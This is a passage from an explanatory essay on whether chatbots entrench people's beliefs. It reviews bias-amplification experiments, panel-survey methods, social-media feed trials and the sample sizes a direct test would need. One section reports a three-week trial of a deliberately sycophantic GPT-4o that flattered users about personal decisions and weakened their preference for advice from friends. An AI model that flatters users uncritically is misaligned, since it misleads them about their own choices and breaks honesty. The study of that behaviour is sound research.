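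The conversations are also old, and involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. People now use chatbots that search the web and remember earlier conversations. Search could weaken the loop by bringing in outside evidence, while memory could strengthen it by feeding users their own past opinions.

### Passing a bias to an AI and back

Laboratory experiments provide better evidence for one part of the hypothesis, that people can pick up a bias from an AI that learned it from people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the average face was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

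The researchers trained a small neural network on these answers. New participants then judged each set of faces, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. In a parallel chain, people took the place of the AI. The table shows how often each group answered "more sad", counting only the new participants' first answers, before they saw anyone else's.

| | First group | Those who learned from the first group | New participants, beforehand | New participants, working with them |
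|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain through an AI | 53% | 65% | 50% | 56%, reaching 61% by the end |
| Chain through people | 53% | 55% | 51% | 51% |

The AI exaggerated the bias because the first group's answers were so inconsistent. When a network can't find a reliable pattern, it can do well by giving the more common answer more often. In a test with random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", the network called every set sad. When the answers were accurate apart from the same slight bias, it reproduced the bias without increasing it.

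People also changed their answer more often when the AI disagreed with them (33% of the time) than when another person did (11%). When Glickman and Sharot presented the AI's answers as a person's, the figure was 17%, so the AI label accounts for much of the difference.

Commercial systems can also introduce bias. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, the image generator Stable Diffusion produced images of white men 85% of the time. Participants who saw such pictures became more likely to pick a white man from a row of faces as the probable manager, while those who saw abstract patterns did not.

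These experiments cover only one turn of the loop. Nobody trained a second AI on the new participants' answers, so we don't know whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off. The mechanism also differs from the one in the lock-in model, where repeated counting makes people too sure of an early estimate. In these experiments, the AI makes the error itself larger.

The experiments also don't show that people had become hard to correct. Before working with the AI, participants who started out slightly biased tended to lose the bias with practice. In another task, estimating the movement of dots, an accurate AI reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they gave their estimates before seeing the AI's. People can evidently learn good judgement from an AI as well as bad. But they were poor at telling which was happening, and thought the accurate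 AI had influenced them more than a biased one when the two had influenced them equally.

### Beliefs that move when the model does

If people rely on an AI heavily enough, their beliefs could become less stable. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes how people might let an AI form, keep or revise a belief for them, much as they let their phones store phone numbers. Belief offloading occurs when a person adopts a belief because of what the AI told her, reasons or acts on it, and continues to be guided by it afterwards.

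Guingrich and colleagues say that someone offloads a belief when she accepts a claim mainly because an AI endorsed it, or keeps believing it because the AI keeps confirming it. If she asks a chatbot to collect the arguments on a policy and then makes up her own mind, they call that delegation instead. Their paper is conceptual and has no data on how often offloading happens.

They point out that most chatbot users rely on the same few chatbots, so an update to one of them could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. Suppose a million people believe that a daily glass of wine is good for the heart because a chatbot told them so, and the next version tells them it isn't. If they keep the belief only because the chatbot confirms it, most of them could drop it the next time they ask. If the belief has become part of how they think, as the third condition requires, many may keep it,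 as the firefighter students kept theirs after learning that the cases were invented.

Before the update, both groups would look the same in a chat log and on any measure of diversity. People in the first group might seem stubborn to a doctor whose evidence they ignored, then change their minds within a day of the update. They would respond readily to the chatbot and hardly at all to anything else. That is good when the new version is right, but they would adopt its errors just as quickly.

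## Following the same people over months, and what a direct test needs

Chat logs show what people typed, but not whether they still hold a belief months later. A panel survey can measure this by asking the same people the same questions several times, often years apart. Two interviews aren't enough to show that someone's belief changed. A woman who says "yes" in 2026 and "no" in 2028 may have changed her mind, or she may have no firm view and give whichever answer comes to her that day. A third interview in 2030 helps distinguish these cases, because if she really changed her mind, she should still say "no".

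### Lasting change and passing change

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two accounts of how adults' answers change. In the active updating account, a person revises her previous answer in response to new events, and the change lasts until something else happens. In the settled disposition account, she has a disposition formed early in life, and events move her answers away from it only briefly.

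These accounts make different predictions about the third interview. If people update actively, the second answer already includes everything useful in the first, so only the second helps to predict the third. If people have settled dispositions, both earlier answers are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey therefore fitted this equation:

third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

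Here α is a constant, and β measures how well people's earlier answers predict their later ones. φ is the weight on the second answer compared with the first. It is 0.5 if people have only settled dispositions and rises towards 1 as more of the changes between the first two interviews persist.

They applied the equation to 183 questions and scales from the General Social Survey, which interviewed American adults three times over four years in panels that ran between 2006 and 2014. For 75 of the 183, they found no evidence of lasting change. Most values of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

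A question about whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape had a φ of 0.62, higher than for at least three-quarters of the items. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If someone's answers vary randomly around a fixed tendency, and they have said "yes" once and "no" once, they are equally likely to say either the third time. So if nobody had really changed their mind, about 129 of the 257 should have repeated their second answer, but 147 did.

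Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. That count is probably too low. If 37 people had really changed their minds and stuck to their new answer, the other 220 would have split evenly, with 110 also repeating their new answer, for a total of 147. But 37 people are still only 1.6% of the sample.

The amount of lasting change depends on what happens in the world as well as on how responsive people are, so a low amount doesn't show that adults hardly ever respond to evidence. Kiley and Vaisey use "updating" for any lasting change, whether or not it came from new information. Confidence in the leaders of the federal executive branch had a φ of 0.95 in the panel where a new president took office between the first two interviews. In a later panel, conducted entirely under Barack Obama, it was 0.57, presumably because people had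 less reason to change their answers, not because they had become more stubborn.

All six questions about gay rights also showed lasting change, during years when leading politicians were changing their own positions. National opinion on legalizing marijuana shifted considerably too, but mostly because younger people replaced older ones. Few individuals changed their minds.

Four years may also be too short to see some changes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six long-running panels, points to growing evidence that attitudes do change after major life transitions.

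### Before and after people start using AI

Suppose a panel study interviews the same people three times before they start using chatbots and three times afterwards. If AI entrenches beliefs, the share of lasting change should be smaller in the second period, provided people saw equally strong evidence in both. With two years between interviews, the study would take a decade.

A direct test would also need a very large panel. In the abortion example, the margin of error around those 37 people runs from about 6 to 68. Detecting a fall of one fifth on a single question like that would require more than 150,000 people in each period. Researchers could use fewer people by combining many questions, as long as AI affected the answers to all of them in a similar way.

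A larger panel wouldn't make chatbot users comparable with non-users. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that American voters under 35 are nearly three times as likely as older voters to say they will seek election information from chatbots. Young adults' attitudes are also less settled. Kiley and Vaisey found that only people aged 30 or under showed lasting change in whether they thought people can be trusted and whether they considered themselves liberal or conservative. A survey comparing users with non-users could therefore find users more open to changing their minds simply because they are younger.

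Researchers can adjust for age, but not easily for curiosity or for the reason someone started using AI. Comparing each person with her own past removes the effect of fixed differences between people, such as upbringing. But it doesn't help if she began using a chatbot when she started university, since university might have changed her attitudes anyway.

φ also misses some of the effects that people worry about. If chatbots pushed everyone towards the ends of the scale but left them in the same order, the change would show up in β, not φ. If chatbots moved everyone in the same direction, it would show up in α.

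### Changing what people see on social media

Random assignment avoids the problem of comparing users with non-users. Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used it on a large scale in a series of experiments on both platforms around the 2020 US election.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) spent three months reducing how often half of 23,377 Facebook users saw posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. These posts made up 36.2% of what those users saw, compared with 53.7% for the other half. The change had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes and beliefs, including how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

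Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the platforms' usual feeds with ones that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but after three months their polarization and political knowledge had not changed significantly. Showing people fewer reshared posts also had no detectable effect on their opinions, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

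In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while a comparison group stopped for one week. Leaving Facebook lowered people's knowledge of recent news by about 0.10 SD, but it changed the gap between the parties' supporters on political issues by less than 0.04 SD in either direction.

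Nyhan and colleagues suggest that their experiment changed only a small part of the information people received. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the typical user saw, and news made up 6.7%. Politically neutral posts, rather than posts from the other side, replaced most of the like-minded posts they removed. A similar limit is likely with chatbots, because someone who mainly uses one to write emails and plan meals will have few conversations that could entrench a political belief.

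A more recent experiment complicates these results. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 X users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, but switching the other way had no comparable effect.

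Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's influence lasts because it leads people to follow conservative activists, and they keep following them after the algorithm is turned off. If so, taking chatbots away from regular users for a few months could show no effect even if the chatbots had already changed them. A trial would also need people who had never used chatbots regularly. However, only 24% of the study's participants had been using the chronological feed, which wasn't X's default, and they may have been easier to influence than the others.

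All these experiments tested whether people's attitudes changed, not how people would respond to new evidence.

### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that ran longer than most studies of agreeable chatbots. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that uncritical support could do harm.

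The sycophantic version did not make people more certain of their views than the neutral one did, although it left them more certain than the challenging one. Certainty stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks, rather than building up gradually as simulations of sycophancy predict. Intellectual humility differed by only 0.01 SD between the sycophantic and neutral groups. With roughly 340 people in each group, the study could have missed a difference of 0.1 SD, but probably not one of 0.3 SD.

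This is only partly reassuring. The chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, and people could choose a different topic each time, so they had little chance to become steadily surer of one belief. The study also never gave people evidence against their views.

Ibrahim and colleagues did find a change that could affect which objections people hear. People usually preferred to ask friends and family for personal advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. People in the sycophantic group were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). Someone who asks a flattering chatbot instead of a blunt friend may keep believing he was right about a quarrel because nobody tells him otherwise, even if he would have listened to the friend.

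Three weeks of assigned conversations is still very different from months of ordinary use. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a research proposal without results, describes a six-month trial. One group would use a chatbot however they liked, another would use one instructed to present several perspectives, and a third would have no access to a chatbot. The trial would measure political attitudes and confidence at the start, after three months and after six.

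With the planned 600 to 900 participants, the proposed trial could reliably detect differences of about 0.23 to 0.28 SD between two groups, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for participants' first answers. The Facebook experiments ruled out effects half that size. The proposed trial also wouldn't measure responsiveness, because it doesn't give participants new evidence.

Other research shows that experiments with AI products in daily life are feasible. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) ran large field experiments with a news app in which AI rewrote articles to suit each reader. Most users wanted less opinionated news, and this preference lasted. The app varied an article's style but kept the news event the same, which could help test how people respond to identical evidence.

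Such experiments matter because people may not choose the conversations that researchers test. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) had people talk to a chatbot that challenged their ideas about the other party, then followed them for longer than the two weeks common in earlier studies. But it acknowledges that committed partisans may be unlikely to seek out such a chatbot, and it recommends field experiments in natural settings.

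### Asking users whether AI makes them doubt

Surveying people is quicker. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarizes a year of surveys of more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. 44.5% said they felt more certain about their beliefs after interacting with AI, and 4.8% said they felt less certain. AI was about a third as likely as social media to make people doubt their beliefs. The organization concludes that AI reinforces beliefs more powerfully than social media does.

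The answers don't support that conclusion, because people use chatbots and social media for different purposes. Someone who asks a chatbot when a bridge opened, and gets the right date, should feel more certain, while someone scrolling through social media may see strangers arguing about immigration and come away with doubts. The survey can't show that chatbot users would have doubted more if they had taken the same question to social media.

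People also can't observe how sure they would have been without AI. They have to remember how sure they were beforehand and guess what caused any change, and they are poor at both. In the 1979 death penalty experiment, participants probably misreported how much their views had changed, and Glickman and Sharot's participants misjudged how much each AI had influenced them.

Even a perfectly accurate report of certainty wouldn't reveal responsiveness.

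What people say they want from AI also may not predict what they choose. In a later survey by the same organization, described in Slachmuijlder's *Designed to Agree* (2026), 77% of users wished AI were better at offering alternative viewpoints and corrections. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly saying it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

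### A test with four groups

A direct test of entrenchment would randomize people twice. Researchers would first assign them to use AI or not for several months. They would then give half of each group the same new evidence, from a source other than the AI, and measure everyone's belief just before and just after. Suppose the evidence counts against the belief, and confidence changes as follows:

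| | Saw the evidence | Did not see it | Effect of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | −12 points | −2 points | −10 points |
| AI | −13 points | −5 points | −8 points |

AI reduced the effect of the evidence by a fifth: the evidence lowered confidence by 8 points among people who used AI, compared with 10 among people who didn't. People who used AI and saw the evidence still moved furthest, because their confidence would have fallen by 5 points even without the evidence. In a study without the middle column, AI would therefore appear to have made them more responsive.

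It takes far more people to detect that 2-point difference than to detect that the evidence works. Suppose individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 25 points, since some people move a lot and others move the wrong way. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the conventional 5% significance level. For the difference between two effects, this requires

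people in each group = 4 × SD² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / difference².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The 4 reflects the four group averages in the calculation, each with its own random error. With an SD of 25 and a difference of 2, each group needs 4,900 people, or 19,600 in total. To detect the 10-point effect of the evidence itself, researchers need to compare only two groups, so the 4 becomes a 2 and each group needs 98 people.

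A study with 100 people in each of the four groups would therefore be too small to measure AI's effect on responsiveness, though it might look adequate because it would clearly show that evidence changes people's minds. Its estimate of AI's effect would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it couldn't distinguish a chatbot that did nothing from one that stopped people responding to evidence altogether.

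| What researchers want to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| Evidence moves beliefs by 10 points | 98 in each of two groups |
| AI halves that effect | 784 in each of four groups |
| AI cuts it by a fifth | 4,900 in each of four groups |
| AI cuts it by a fifth, with ten claims per person | About 800 in each of two groups |

The study by Nyhan and colleagues was large enough for the trial in the third row, so such a trial is possible, though expensive. The last row shows a cheaper design, in which each person judges ten unrelated claims and sees evidence about a random five of them. Researchers can compare how much each person's judgments change on those five and on the other five, so they need only an AI group and a group without AI.

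The figure of 800 assumes that a person's random changes on different claims are only weakly correlated (0.2). It would rise to nearly 900 if people's responsiveness also varied with a standard deviation of 5 points. A drawback is that people who answer ten such questions may work out what the study is about.

Entrenchment also means that people stay less responsive to evidence, so researchers would need to repeat the test with new claims and new evidence some months after participants stopped using the assigned AI.

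### Choosing the questions and the evidence

The evidence has to be new to every participant. If Ruth's chatbot told her about the exam results in March, seeing them again in June shouldn't change her confidence, and a researcher who didn't know this would record her as unresponsive. AI could then appear to entrench people's beliefs because it had kept them well informed. Researchers can avoid this by using findings not published before the day of the test, or by producing the evidence themselves.

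Researchers could use computer messages of known strength about political facts, as Hill did. They could then check whether people respond as much as they should, as well as whether the AI group responds less than the other group. Questions with known answers would also show whether people end up closer to the truth. But people may treat a computer's message about a statistic very differently from a news report about their own political party, so a trial should include ordinary evidence too.

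A direct test should also include evidence both for and against people's beliefs. If AI users respond less to both kinds, they may just be paying less attention to surveys, but if they respond less only to evidence against their beliefs, they are discounting what they don't want to hear.

Months of AI use could also change people's starting beliefs, as Omar's conversation changed his, and this alone could produce the 2-point difference in the example. If evidence lowers people without AI from 70% to 60%, the same evidence, given full weight, lowers AI users who start at 80% to 72%, a drop of 8 points instead of 10. Researchers should therefore compare the groups in log-odds.

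Converting answers to log-odds doesn't help when they are at the very top of the scale, where most of Velez and Liu's participants placed their core beliefs. A trial could therefore use several kinds of claim, including some that people start out unsure about and some that matter more to them. It should report results separately for claims people had discussed with the AI, because AI might entrench those beliefs without making people less responsive in general.

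### Dropout, stray AI use and changing models

People leave long studies, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose a tenth of the AI group would not have responded to the evidence at all, and all of them drop out before the test. If the full AI group would have moved by 8 points on average and the comparison group moves by 10, the people remaining in the AI group move by 8.9, and the measured difference shrinks from 2 points to 1.1.

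The groups should therefore have similar dropout rates, measured in the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues report dropout of 15.7% in the AI groups and 10% in the group without AI. But the AI groups' figure includes anyone who missed even one of 12 sessions, while the group without AI only had to complete two surveys. Allcott and colleagues had the comparison group give up social media for a week, partly so that both groups would start with a similar experience. About 90% of each Facebook group completed the main survey after the election.

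The people who join may also be unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the study by Allcott and colleagues, and 19,857 of them, about one in 530, ended up in the main analysis. Someone willing to be paid to give up chatbots for six months probably relies on them less than someone who refuses.

Keeping AI away from the comparison group may be the hardest part. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 62% of voters planned to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Google often puts an AI-written summary above its results. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) studied such summaries on health topics including raw milk and fluoride in tap water. A person can therefore be influenced by AI without opening a chatbot. Others need AI for work, and researchers can't reasonably ask them to stop.

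A trial would realistically compare more AI use with less, and would have to record how much each person used. In the Facebook experiment, people paid to stay away still logged in on some days, but their daily use was about 83% lower than the comparison group's. If an AI trial achieved a difference that large, the expected 2-point effect would shrink to about 1.7 points, and each of the four groups would need about 7,100 people instead of 4,900. If 80% of the AI group and 20% of the comparison group used AI, each group would need about 13,600.

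Dropping the people who didn't follow instructions would undo the random assignment, because people who can't stay away from a chatbot differ from people who can. Allcott and colleagues instead compared the groups as originally assigned, then scaled up the result to account for how much the groups' use differed. This estimates the effect on people whose use the payment changed, but the scaling also increases the margin of error.

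Finally, the AI will change. If a company replaces its model halfway through a six-month trial, the result is an average over two systems, which might affect people in opposite ways. Researchers could keep one version throughout, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, but their model, from November 2024, was already over a year old when they ran their studies in early 2026. Researchers could instead let the model change and start groups of participants at different times, each with its own comparison group. The trial would then reflect what people use, but finding out whether one version entrenched beliefs more than another would take several times as many people again.
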